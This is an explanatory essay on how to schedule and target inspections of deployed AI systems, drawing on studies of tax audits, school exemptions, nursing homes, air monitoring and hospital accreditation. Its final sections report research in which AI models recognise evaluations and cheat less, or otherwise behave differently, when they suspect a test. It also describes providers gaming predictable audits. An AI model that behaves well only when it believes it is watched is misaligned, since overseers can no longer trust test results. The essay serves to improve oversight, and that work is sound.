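Suppose a low earner's tax return has an 80 per cent chance of a $1,000 error and a high earner's has a 20 per cent chance of a $20,000 error. An agency that wants few fruitless audits would pick the first, while one that wants to recover the most unpaid tax would pick the second, which is worth $4,000 on average compared with $800. But if the first audit takes five hours and the second takes 40, the first recovers $160 an hour and the second only $100, so an agency that wants the most revenue per hour would also audit the low earner. *Algorithmic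 Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found in IRS data that predicting the size of errors instead of their likelihood moved audits towards high earners and raised more revenue, but that a narrow focus on return on investment could undo the shift.

Staffing also pushes agencies toward violations that are easier to check. From 2010 to 2019, the IRS lost 15 per cent of the examiners who audit by mail, but 25 to 40 per cent of those who audit in person, which is how it more often audits high earners. An AI authority whose staff can read a website but not test a model may similarly end up looking mainly for missing notices.

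As a remedy, Elzayn and colleagues tested targeting all underreported tax while auditing the same number of people who claim the credit. This would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and detect more noncompliance. Audits would cost more on average, because more of them would examine business income and deductions instead of whether a child qualifies as a dependant.

Race-blind selection did not prevent the disparity, so an AI authority would need to measure whom its ranking selects and whom it leaves out. A tax audit burdens the taxpayer, but an inspection of the housing chatbot may protect the tenants, and those who rarely complain could miss that protection.

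### Exemptions for good performers

Risk-based systems often reward good performance with fewer inspections, and England went further by ending routine inspections for its top-rated schools. *A return to inspection* (2022), by the national schools inspectorate, Ofsted, explains that in 2012 the education ministry exempted primary and secondary schools rated "outstanding" to reduce the burden of inspection and give successful schools more freedom. Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if complaints, staffing data or exam results raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly, for example by taking on another age group.

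The exemption ended in 2020, after Ofsted warned that more than a thousand schools had gone at least ten years without an inspection. Schools Week's *Four in five outstanding schools lose top Ofsted grade* reports that 308 of the 370 exempt schools that had a full inspection in 2021/22 were downgraded. Most fell one grade, to "good", but about a fifth fell at least two.

These figures do not measure how much the exemption itself harmed schools. Ofsted first inspected the schools that had waited longest, an average of 13 years, according to Education Business' *Eighty per cent of formerly outstanding schools downgraded* (2022). The inspectors also used a newer framework, so a school could lose its grade without getting worse. There was also no comparison group of outstanding schools that had kept their regular inspections, some of which would have declined too. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding'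 schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports that 40 per cent of the formerly exempt schools Ofsted inspected in a later year kept the top grade.

The results show that the old ratings had become unreliable, and that monitoring data and complaints had not made up for the lack of inspections. Parents were choosing schools using grades that were often more than a decade old. The Department for Education's *88% of schools now rated good or outstanding* (2022) gives this as a reason for ending the exemption, and adds that the exemption had left many schools without the challenge of regular inspection.

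An exemption for AI should expire much sooner. The city agency could excuse a chatbot from routine inspection for two years after a clean result, but end the exemption immediately if the provider replaced the underlying model. It should also keep exempt systems in its random draws. If it inspected 50 exempt systems and found 15 in breach, it would know within a year that its exemptions were too generous.

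### What could predict risk for AI systems

The workplace study drew on thousands of inspections and years of injury records. The city agency has 100 inspections a year, and if it finds a breach in 20 of them, it cannot reliably tell which of several dozen characteristics predict a breach, so it will have to begin with a simple score based largely on judgement.

The predictors that Johnson and colleagues used are a reasonable source of ideas. The AI equivalents below are suggestions that an authority would have to test.

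| Predictor of workplace injuries | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked and number of employees | Number of people affected, and what they stand to lose | Operators may not count the people affected |
| Injuries in each of the past few years | Successful appeals, corrected decisions and known incidents | Hidden harms leave few records |
| Past inspections, including those after complaints | Inspections of the provider's other products; complaints per 1,000 users | Few inspections so far, and some groups rarely complain |
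| Average injury rate in the industry | Results from other systems built on the same model | Customers may configure it differently |
| Age of the business | Time since the last major update | New versions may be better or worse |
| How promptly the business pays its bills | The provider's finances, or cuts to its testing staff | Only an indirect sign of poor safety |

The number of people a system affects is probably the most useful factor for choosing which systems to inspect, because the agency can estimate it without inspecting anything. It might vary between systems by a factor of a thousand, from 100 to 100,000, while the chance of a breach might vary only by a factor of four, from 10 to 40 per cent. Ranking systems by the number of people affected alone would therefore put most of them in roughly the right order of expected harm. The EU's list of high-risk uses works a little like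 this, since it depends on a system's purpose rather than its record.

A system's record predicts its future behavior less well when the system is updated often. If the housing chatbot gets a major update every three months, a four-year record covers 16 versions. The provider's habits probably change more slowly, so the agency should keep a record for each provider as well as each product, noting, for example, whether the provider tests updates before releasing them.

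The agency could also let old results fade. After each major update it could set

new estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × average for similar systems,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the old result still deserves. Suppose similar chatbots have a 20 per cent chance of a breach, and a clean inspection has lowered the estimate for this one to 4 per cent. With w = 0.5, the estimate would rise to 12 per cent after one update and 16 per cent after two. The agency could learn a better value for w by reinspecting a random sample of updated systems. If systems that had passed before an update did no better afterwards than the rest, w should be close to 0.

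Scores like these predict breaches and harm, but not how much an inspection would help. To measure that, the agency could copy OSHA's lottery. It could list the 200 systems with the highest scores, inspect 75 of them at random, and run the same short remote test on all 200 a year later. If about half the systems failed, the agency could reliably detect a difference between the inspected systems and the others after one year only if it was at least about 20 percentage points. Four years of lotteries would lower that minimum to about 10 points. Finding out which kinds of system benefit most from an inspection would take many more cases than one city has, so several authorities would need to use the same test and pool their results.

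## Predictable and unpredictable timing

After the city agency chooses a system to inspect, it has to decide when to visit. Even an unannounced visit is easy to predict if the inspection hazard (the chance of a visit, given the time since the last one) rises and falls sharply.

Suppose the agency has the staff to inspect the hospital's hiring tool about once a year. It never announces the date, but it comes 10 to 14 months after its previous visit, with each of those five months equally likely. For nine months after a visit, the hospital can be sure that nobody will come. The chance of a visit is one in five in month 10. If nobody comes then, four possible months remain, so the chance in month 11 is one in four. It keeps rising until month 14, when a visit is certain.

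The agency could instead roll a 12-sided die every month and visit whenever it lands on 1. Visits would still be 12 months apart on average, but the hospital could not use the calendar to predict the next one.

| Months since the last visit | Chance of a visit this month, yearly schedule | Chance of a visit this month, monthly die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 8 per cent |
| 10 | 20 per cent | 8 per cent |
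| 11 | 25 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 12 | 33 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 13 | 50 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 14 | 100 per cent | 8 per cent |

The drawback of the die is that about one system in eight would go two years without a visit.

Most real schedules look more like the yearly one. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) plotted the hazard for nine American inspection programmes, including those for nursing homes, New York restaurants, mines, subsidised housing, and makers of drugs, food and tobacco. In all nine, the time since the last visit was a good predictor of whether the next was close.

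The penalty partly determines whether this matters. Suppose the hospital saves $5,000 a month by not having recruiters check the tool's rejections, and an inspector can see only what the hospital is doing that month. If the fine is $100,000, complying is cheaper than risking the fine whenever the chance of a visit that month is above 5 per cent. The hospital would comply every month with the die, but on the yearly schedule it would comply only from month 10 until the visit, which is three months in 12 on average.

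If the fine is only $50,000, the chance has to be above 10 per cent to deter the hospital. The hospital would then never comply if a die decided the timing, but would still comply for three months in 12 under the yearly schedule. Spreading the risk evenly over the year helps only if the risk at any given time is high enough to deter.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Economists have also found cases in which a fixed inspection date is better even when penalties are large. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model an authority that oversees an agent on a long project. At every moment, the agent secretly either works or shirks. The project can end in a breakthrough, which comes only while the agent works, or in a breakdown, which comes only while the agent shirks, and everyone can see either outcome. Inspections cost money and, in the simplest version,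 always reveal whether the agent has ever shirked. If the agent has, the authority ends the project. Ball and Knoepfle look for the cheapest timing that keeps the agent working throughout.

Suppose a research team has a 10 per cent chance of a breakthrough in each month it works, and its funder plans to inspect it at the end of month 12 if it hasn't had one. A hard-working team has only a 28 per cent chance (0.9¹²) of reaching that date without a breakthrough, so the funder will probably never have to pay for the inspection. An idle team is certain to be inspected. If the funder instead tosses a coin to choose between month 6 and month 18, an idle team still goes uninspected for 12 months on average, but the chance of having to inspect a hard-working team rises to 34 per cent, which raises the funder's expected cost without strengthening the deterrent.

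Suppose an operator's job is to prevent a disaster, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each month that the operator neglects its duties. An inspection fixed at month 12 has only a 28 per cent chance of coming before the disaster. If a coin toss decides between month 6 and month 18, the chance rises to 34 per cent. If a 12-sided die is rolled each month and one number triggers the inspection, it is 43 per cent, although the average wait is 12 months in all three cases. Negligence will probably lead to a disaster before a late inspection, so the possibility of an early one is the greater threat to a negligent operator. The die also removes a weakness of the coin toss, under which an operator that isn't inspected in month 6 knows it is safe until month 18.

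Ball and Knoepfle prove that evenly spaced inspections cost the least if the rate of breakthroughs while the agent works (λ_G) is higher than the rate of breakdowns while the agent shirks (λ_B). If λ_B is higher, random inspections with a constant hazard rate cost the least. There is no upper limit on how many times more the wrong choice can cost.

The best timing changes if shirking does not always leave evidence. An inspection soon after a clean one is then unlikely to find anything new, so spacing inspections out works better. For work that prevents breakdowns, the best schedule has a period with no inspections after each visit, some chance of a visit at the moment that period ends, and then a constant chance of a visit at each moment until one occurs. If inspections are very imprecise, evenly spaced ones are best for both kinds of work.

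### Deterrence and fresh information

An authority may also want to know how operators are doing now. With inspections exactly 12 months apart, its latest result for any system is six months old on average. With the die, the average age is about a year, because the long gaps take up so much of the time.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies this trade-off for a firm that cares about its reputation for quality. Regular reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants information, while random inspections with a constant hazard are best if it mainly wants the firm to make an effort. A 2018 version of the paper describes a practical way to combine the two aims, in which the regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and picks firms to inspect at random from the second.

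Self-reporting can be another reason for regular inspections. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) model a firm that is supposed to comply and to disclose its own breaches. In this model, the regulator achieves the most compliance by inspecting on a predictable cycle and suspending inspections while the firm has a self-reported breach. This is relevant to AI because governments depend on companies to disclose many incidents.

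### Which case fits AI

Most safety duties for deployed AI are meant to prevent failures. The housing chatbot's provider has to keep it from mishandling a gas leak or revealing one tenant's messages to another. Nothing visible happens while the provider does this well, and neglect eventually leads to a failure. In Ball and Knoepfle's model, inspections for such duties should be random, perhaps with a short inspection-free period after each one.

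Other duties, such as writing missing documentation, building a bias test or correcting a known fault, have an end point. These are closer to the research team's project, and a fixed inspection date also gives the operator a deadline.

The model fits hidden harm less well, because a hiring tool that wrongly rejects women may run for years without a visible breakdown. Ball and Knoepfle find that with neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, the best schedule is generally periodic. This result assumes that inspectors can uncover past misconduct. Ball and Knoepfle contrast their model with an earlier one by the economist Edward Lazear, in which monitoring reveals only current behaviour. In Lazear's model, the cheapest approach is to spread monitoring at random over all the times when the authority wants good behaviour.

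The case for surprise inspections depends heavily on record-keeping. If a hospital has to keep full logs and every version of its AI tool, an inspector who arrives on a known date can still examine what the tool did nine months earlier. If the logs go back only 30 days, the hospital can neglect the tool for 11 months and fix the problems in the month before an annual inspection.

### Nursing homes between inspections

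These theories are usually hard to test because researchers seldom see what operators do between inspections. US nursing homes are an exception, because they report their daily staffing from payroll records and the government has detailed records of patients' care and deaths.

Gandhi and colleagues used staffing data from 2017 to 2019 and patient data from 2013 to 2019. Their index of effort combined several measures, including hours of care per resident, hours worked by registered nurses, weekend staffing, and how rarely homes used physical restraints or antipsychotic drugs. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections.

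State inspectors come unannounced, but 74 per cent of their visits were 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of another visit was close to zero just after an inspection and began to rise sharply at about week 35.

Effort followed a U shape between inspections. It jumped during an inspection, when homes seem to have called in extra staff, then fell for about 20 weeks but stayed above its mid-cycle level. Inspectors may return during those weeks to check that a home has corrected its faults. Effort then stayed flat until the next inspection became likely, when it rose again.

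Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4 per cent lower mortality. Outside the week of the inspection, effort varied by only around 0.15 standard deviations, so the differences in survival were also small, and they were concentrated among patients in the first 90 days of their stay. For-profit homes varied their effort more than non-profit ones.

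Gandhi and colleagues tested several other explanations. Patients' predicted survival, based on their health before admission, hardly changed over the cycle, which suggests that homes were not admitting healthier patients when an inspection was near. The pattern was similar when the researchers followed patients for up to a year, so the extra care was probably not postponing deaths by only a few days. Effort rose sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as it should if homes were responding to the risk of a visit. The evidence that predictable timing affects care is strong, though some of the link between effort and survival could come from changes that the index does not measure.

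### Simulating less predictable visits

No state has tried making these inspections fully unpredictable. To estimate the effect, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home weighs the effort required against the benefit of doing well if inspectors arrive soon. They fitted it to the observed pattern and simulated other schedules with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about current quality |
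|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictable, every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3 per cent |
| Current schedule | 886 | 56.3 per cent |
| Unpredictable, with the same chance every week | 978 | 54.8 per cent |

In the last column, 100 per cent means the regulator always knows a home's exact quality. Unpredictable timing saves 10 per cent more lives than the current schedule but gives the regulator 2.7 per cent less information.

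The gain arises because, in the observed data, effort rises quickly when the risk of an inspection first goes up and more slowly after that. A steady risk of about 2 per cent a week therefore produces more total effort than months of almost no risk followed by weeks of high risk. In the fitted model, a home's results also depend mostly on recent effort, with a weight of 75 per cent on the week of the inspection and 19 per cent on the week before, so a home gains little from working hard in the middle of the cycle.

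The loss of information is small for two reasons. Nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator learns over the years whatever the schedule. The rest is temporary, and its correlation with later quality has a half-life of about 13 weeks, so a six-month-old result is already a poor guide to it. To prefer the current schedule, a regulator would have to value one percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year.

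More frequent inspections would save more lives than better timing. A 25 per cent increase on the current schedule would save 226 more lives a year, but some states already struggle to carry out the inspections they are required to do. Making both changes would save a total of 1,225 lives a year.

These figures are less certain than the observed U shape. Gandhi and colleagues give a range of 88 to 96 for the extra lives saved by unpredictable timing, but that range reflects only uncertainty about the model's parameters. It doesn't account for the possibility that homes would be slow to notice the new pattern or would respond to it differently than the model assumes. The simulations may also understate the value of inspections as a whole, because they leave out the faults that are corrected because of inspections.

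Giving each home the same chance of inspection every week would also conflict with the law, because more than a quarter of the gaps between inspections would exceed the 15-month limit. A state could keep the weekly chance constant for 14 months after each inspection and then visit any home it had missed. Homes would know that a visit was coming at the end of that period, but they could no longer count on having no visit in the first months.

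### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air monitoring in the United States was even more predictable, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the sampling dates. Counties must keep airborne fine particles below a national limit. If they fail, local factories face stricter permits and the state can lose road funding. Many monitoring sites took a sample only every sixth day, which cost about $21,000 a year, roughly half as much as daily sampling.

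Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, the air was 1.6 per cent dirtier on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 per cent if the county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and there was no gap if its pollution had been well below the limit.

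Sites that took samples every day also had no gap around them. When a six-day site closed, the gap around it disappeared, because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back only on monitoring days, without polluting more afterward to compensate.

Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. These extra warnings made up only about 100 of the 6,232 Zou studied, so they cannot explain the whole gap. Large gaps were more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can probably shift production from one day to another.

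Monitoring every third day seemed to solve most of the problem, since the gap at those sites was under 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found the opposite, using data from 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9 per cent higher when three-day sites were off and 4 per cent higher when daily sites were off, while the result for six-day sites was inconclusive.

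A public calendar cannot explain the gap at daily sites, which are meant to run all the time. The inspector general suggested that local agencies might schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air, but found none that had. The gap may also be partly due to the inspector general's method. Zou used satellite readings alone, while the inspector general used estimates that combined satellite, weather and ground monitor data. Such estimates could be less accurate on days when the local monitor is off.

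When the inspector general examined sites individually, 35.7 per cent of 423 intermittent sites had dirtier air on days without scheduled monitoring, and some had cleaner air. The evaluation did not establish deliberate wrongdoing at any site. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. The office had already stopped publishing the monitoring calendar in December 2024.

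### Fish sellers who learned the schedule

The air studies compare days on an existing schedule. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment in Chile that assigned different inspection schedules at random. The researchers worked with the national fisheries service during the September 2015 ban on selling hake, a threatened fish. Chilean fish sellers travel in groups called circuits, which set up in different street markets on different days of the week. The service sent inspectors to 83 of 106 circuits. Sellers caught with fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish.

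Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular timetable, such as the same weekday and hour every week, and the other 44 on varying days. Separately, the researchers assigned 34 circuits to two visits a week and 49 to one. Trained shoppers then posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

| Type of inspection | Extra fall in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with uninspected circuits |
|---|---|
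| Predictable | 6.0 percentage points |
| Unpredictable | 19.2 percentage points |
| Twice a week | 7.0 percentage points |
| Once a week | 16.2 percentage points |

The result for timing is fairly solid, since chance would produce a difference that large only about 4 times in 100 if both kinds of timetable worked equally well. Sellers who had seen inspectors at only one of their markets tended to sell hake at the others.

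The result for frequency is much weaker, since chance alone would produce such a difference 28 times in 100. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think frequent visits taught sellers how to avoid fines. Some hid the hake behind the stall, and others put it on ice and said they had caught it before the ban, a claim inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks. In the researchers' model, though, frequent visits work better again in the long run, once sellers have little left to learn. The experiment gives an AI authority some reason to close a loophole before repeating an inspection that operators have learned to pass. It lasted only a month, so it is not a good reason to inspect less often.

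Unpredictable visits were harder to organise because inspectors had to be on call for longer. The model also has an exception similar to the hospital's $50,000 fine. If the authority has too few inspectors to deter sales at every market, it does better in the long run by concentrating them on one market.

### Yearly audits of AI systems

Large online platforms in the EU and employers that use hiring tools in New York must have an audit every year, so they know roughly when to expect it. They may be able to exploit this predictability more easily than nursing homes can. A home needs weeks to find more nurses, while the housing chatbot's provider can switch on a stricter safety filter in a minute and switch it off when the auditors leave.

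Auditors can keep a fixed date and still make the audit hard to prepare for by randomly choosing which days of the past year to examine. Suppose the chatbot breaks a rule on one day in five. If the auditors wait until the year has ended and then pick ten days from it, they have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one day when it broke a rule. An audit of the current system would find nothing if the provider behaves well only while the auditors are there.

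This also requires complete logs and old versions of the chatbot. If the auditors choose the days in advance, they have to keep them secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows in simulations why a random schedule should stay private.

The logs don't show whether some duties are being met, such as having someone available to take over when a tenant reports an emergency. The authority could add a few brief checks of these duties at random times. Evidence from the nursing homes suggests that the months after a full inspection are a good time for some of these checks. The homes' effort stayed higher while inspectors might still return, even though the next full inspection was far away.

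### Inspection after each major update

If every major update triggers an inspection and nothing else does, the provider controls the timing. It could release a carefully prepared version, pass the inspection, and then loosen the safety filter through a series of minor changes. It might also delay a security fix to avoid an inspection.

The agency could instead make an inspection more likely after an update without making it certain. Suppose each of the city's 1,000 systems has two major updates a year. The agency could give every system a 0.5 per cent chance of an inspection in an ordinary month and a 2.5 per cent chance in the month after an update. The expected number of inspections is then

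1,000 × (10 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.025) = 100 a year,

which is what the agency can afford. Half of them would follow updates. The provider would have little reason to delay a fix, and no month would be completely safe.

These chances are still too low to deter the hospital in the earlier example. Even with a $100,000 fine, it would comply only if the monthly chance of inspection was above 5 per cent. Maintaining that chance takes an average of 0.6 inspections per system a year, so 100 inspections are enough for about 166 of the city's 1,000 systems.

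## Advance notice and recognisable tests

An operator can be ready for an inspection because the agency announced the date, because the operator worked it out from earlier visits, or because the operator recognised a test already under way. An AI system may also recognise a test, even if nobody running the system does.

Inspections can be predictable even when the agency doesn't announce them. Nursing homes in the US timing study could largely guess when to expect one. The agency can randomise the dates, but the housing chatbot's provider may still notice an inspector who poses as a tenant and asks 200 questions about gas leaks in an hour. If the inspector's questions look like any other tenant's, it hardly matters whether the provider knows the date.

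### What operators do with a warning

Notice has practical advantages. With a week's warning, the hospital can make sure that the recruiter who runs its hiring tool is at work, ask the supplier to export the decision logs, and reschedule that day's interviews. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may spend the morning looking for someone who can log in. Managers may also be more open with inspectors if they don't feel ambushed. Some will correct faults before the visit, which saves the inspectors work.

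The main objection is that these corrections may not last. Suppose the hospital's tool and procedures have ten faults, and inspectors find half of the faults present when they arrive. A surprise inspection finds five, and the hospital corrects them. With notice, the hospital repairs six in advance, and the inspectors find two of the other four. If all six advance repairs last, the announced inspection has removed eight faults. If only two last, it has removed four, one fewer than the surprise inspection. In this example, notice removes more faults than surprise only if more than half of the advance repairs last. Either way, the agency records two faults instead of five.

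Some repairs are more likely than others to last after an inspection. Once the hospital has written a missing bias test or turned on its logs, it has little reason to undo the work. But if it assigns an extra recruiter to read the tool's rejections, it saves money by ending the arrangement when the inspectors leave.

A compromise is to give very short notice. Australia now requires this for accreditation assessments, in which outside reviewers check hospitals against set standards. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, the protocol for a study of such assessments, gives 48 hours as an example. Two days is enough to find a password but not to retrain a hospital's nurses. A software company can replace a model in that time, so short notice is less useful for inspecting an AI system's current behaviour.

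### The Danish hospital trial

A Danish trial tested the effect of notice directly. Doctors had complained that preparing for accreditation visits took time away from patients, and the accreditation institute wanted to know whether to make its visits unannounced. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, report that they invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals to take part. They randomly assigned 12 of the 23 that did to unannounced visits and the other 11 to announced ones.

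Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and assumed that the inspection would take place on the two days before it. The surveyors inspected the announced group on those days but arrived at the other hospitals about three months early.

Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators, including how staff identified patients and how quickly they reacted to test results. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of checks on unannounced visits and 96.5 per cent on announced ones. After adjustment the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

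Ehlers and colleagues had expected unannounced visits to double the rate of shortcomings found, from 5 to 10 per cent of checks. The results make an effect that large very unlikely, but the trial does not rule out that surprise visits find many more problems. Announced visits found shortcomings in 3.5 per cent of checks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for unannounced visits runs from 1.3 percentage points lower to 2.5 points higher. An extra 2.5 points would be an increase of about 70 per cent.

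The hospitals given notice also had little reason to prepare. The institute had agreed not to publish the trial's results or let them affect accreditation. The scheme was also losing support, and Denmark ended mandatory accreditation for public hospitals in 2015, according to *Accreditation as a management tool*, a survey of Danish hospital managers. Some of the managers given notice may have decided to do nothing, although the researchers could not confirm this. An AI operator facing a large fine would probably make more use of a warning.

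The trial weakens one argument for notice, because surveyors on unannounced visits reported no trouble finding the staff or records they needed. Hospital staff also responded well to these visits. However, a hospital ward always has someone on duty, whereas the only engineer who can explain the hiring tool may work for a supplier in another country.

### Better care while inspectors are present

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

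Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted at other times. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The researchers also shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real gap was larger than 99.5 per cent of the gaps this produced. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points, or about 6 per cent fewer deaths.

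It is unclear what the hospitals did differently. They admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them for about as long, and the study found no significant change in the rate of a common hospital infection or in other measures of safety. Jena suggests in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that closer attention during the visits may have influenced doctors' decisions.

Nursing homes respond more visibly to inspections. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used payroll and patient records from more than 15,000 American homes. Staffing rose most on the day before the inspection ended, when the average home used 23.6 more staff hours than usual (5.9 per cent). Most of the extra nursing hours came from the homes' own employees, who seem to have worked additional shifts. The day after the inspection, staffing was back to its usual level or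 slightly below.

The homes also reduced the number of patients in their care, which increased the number of staff per patient. On the peak days, admissions fell by 9 per cent and temporary discharges, in which a patient leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by 4 per cent. Nearly all the extra discharges were to hospitals. The changes amount to about seven fewer admissions and one extra temporary discharge a day for every 100 homes. Few patients were affected, but any who went to hospital unnecessarily were worse off because of the inspection.

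Some homes may have known that inspectors were coming. The records reliably show only when inspections ended, so Chen and Dillender could not establish when homes began to respond. But temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing, which suggests that some homes prepared before the inspectors arrived.

The inspectors' ratings were still useful for comparing homes. Healthier patients may choose better homes, so the researchers compared patients by how much closer they lived to a high-rated home than to a low-rated one. They estimated that staying in a high-rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. The ratings predicted survival better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection.

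Temporary improvement matters most when an authority applies a fixed standard. If every operator scores ten points higher than usual during an inspection, their ranking stays the same, but some operators that should fail will pass.

The Danish trial is consistent with these American studies. It compared two groups of hospitals that both had surveyors in the building, while the American studies compared periods with and without inspectors. If staff are more careful whenever someone is watching, both Danish groups would have looked better than usual, and comparing them would not show the improvement. The American nursing homes also had more at stake, because their ratings influence where patients go and the worst homes can lose public funding.

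If an agency withholds the inspection date, the operator will find it harder to prepare, but people may still behave differently once the inspectors arrive. To see ordinary behaviour, inspectors need evidence from times when the operator did not know anyone was looking.

### Inspecting AI without a visit

Such evidence is easier to get for AI than for nursing care, because inspectors can use a chatbot as customers do or read its past responses.

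Interviews and requests for documents usually need some notice, but the agency can limit what the operator gains from it. Its letter can order the operator to preserve all its records immediately, and inspectors can examine logs from before the letter arrived. Suppose a hospital's recruiters opened 5 per cent of low-scoring job applications in the month before the letter and 60 per cent in the week after. The inspectors would learn that the recruiters normally open few of these applications and could have been opening far more.

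Inspectors can send test queries through ordinary user accounts without giving notice. If the housing chatbot is open to anyone, an inspector working from home can ask it about rent increases. If it requires a tenancy number, one of the forty housing associations could provide a test account without telling the software company. This would reveal how the company's product behaves, although the association would know about the test.

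Covert tests can cause harm. A false report of a gas leak could send out an emergency crew, and an invented applicant could take an interview from a real one. The agency needs a way to call off the crew and should withdraw its invented applications as soon as the tool has scored them. It also needs legal authority to use invented identities, which a company's terms of service may forbid.

Inspectors cannot open an account to test the fraud-scoring model, because only the benefits office uses it. They would have to sample its logs, which record decisions it made before there was any sign of an inspection.

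| Source of evidence | Notice | Powers needed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | Usually a few days | Demand and preserve records; question staff | Legal advice for the operator; confidentiality for staff who speak openly |
| Queries through ordinary accounts | None | Use invented identities; test without the operator's consent | Written approval for each test; limits on volume; a way to cancel real-world consequences |
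| Stored logs | None before the period under review | Require operators to keep logs; copy them | Removal of names; restricted access; a date for deleting copies |

### Models that recognise tests

Inspectors who use an ordinary account may hide their identity from the operator, but the model may still recognise that the situation is artificial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96 per cent of cases in one test the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

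A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if there were signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts met this standard, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures but objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether treating the situation as a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

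Other developers' models recognise tests too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The results are very tentative, according to peralice, who tested only this one change to the instructions, picked as the most "telling" of those in an earlier post.

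Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose of the evaluation moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score substantially in the other. The sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it had an effect.

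An inspector cannot mark down every test result by a fixed amount, because the error could be in either direction. The problem is probably smaller for routine questions. A question about rent increases looks the same whether a tenant or an inspector types it, while a staged emergency is more likely to seem artificial.

### Checking tests against real use

Records of real use avoid much of this problem, because the people in them really wanted something from the system. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such records in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. In these conversations, the new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

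Researchers checked their forecasts for several models in the GPT-5 series against what happened after release, and compared them with predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The comparison covered 13 cases in which the frequency of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts were right about the direction of change in 12 cases, and the predictions from the difficult prompts were right in seven.

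The method still made some large errors. For GPT-5.4, one kind of cheating was 21 times as common in real use as forecast. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked for that model, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that worked differently.

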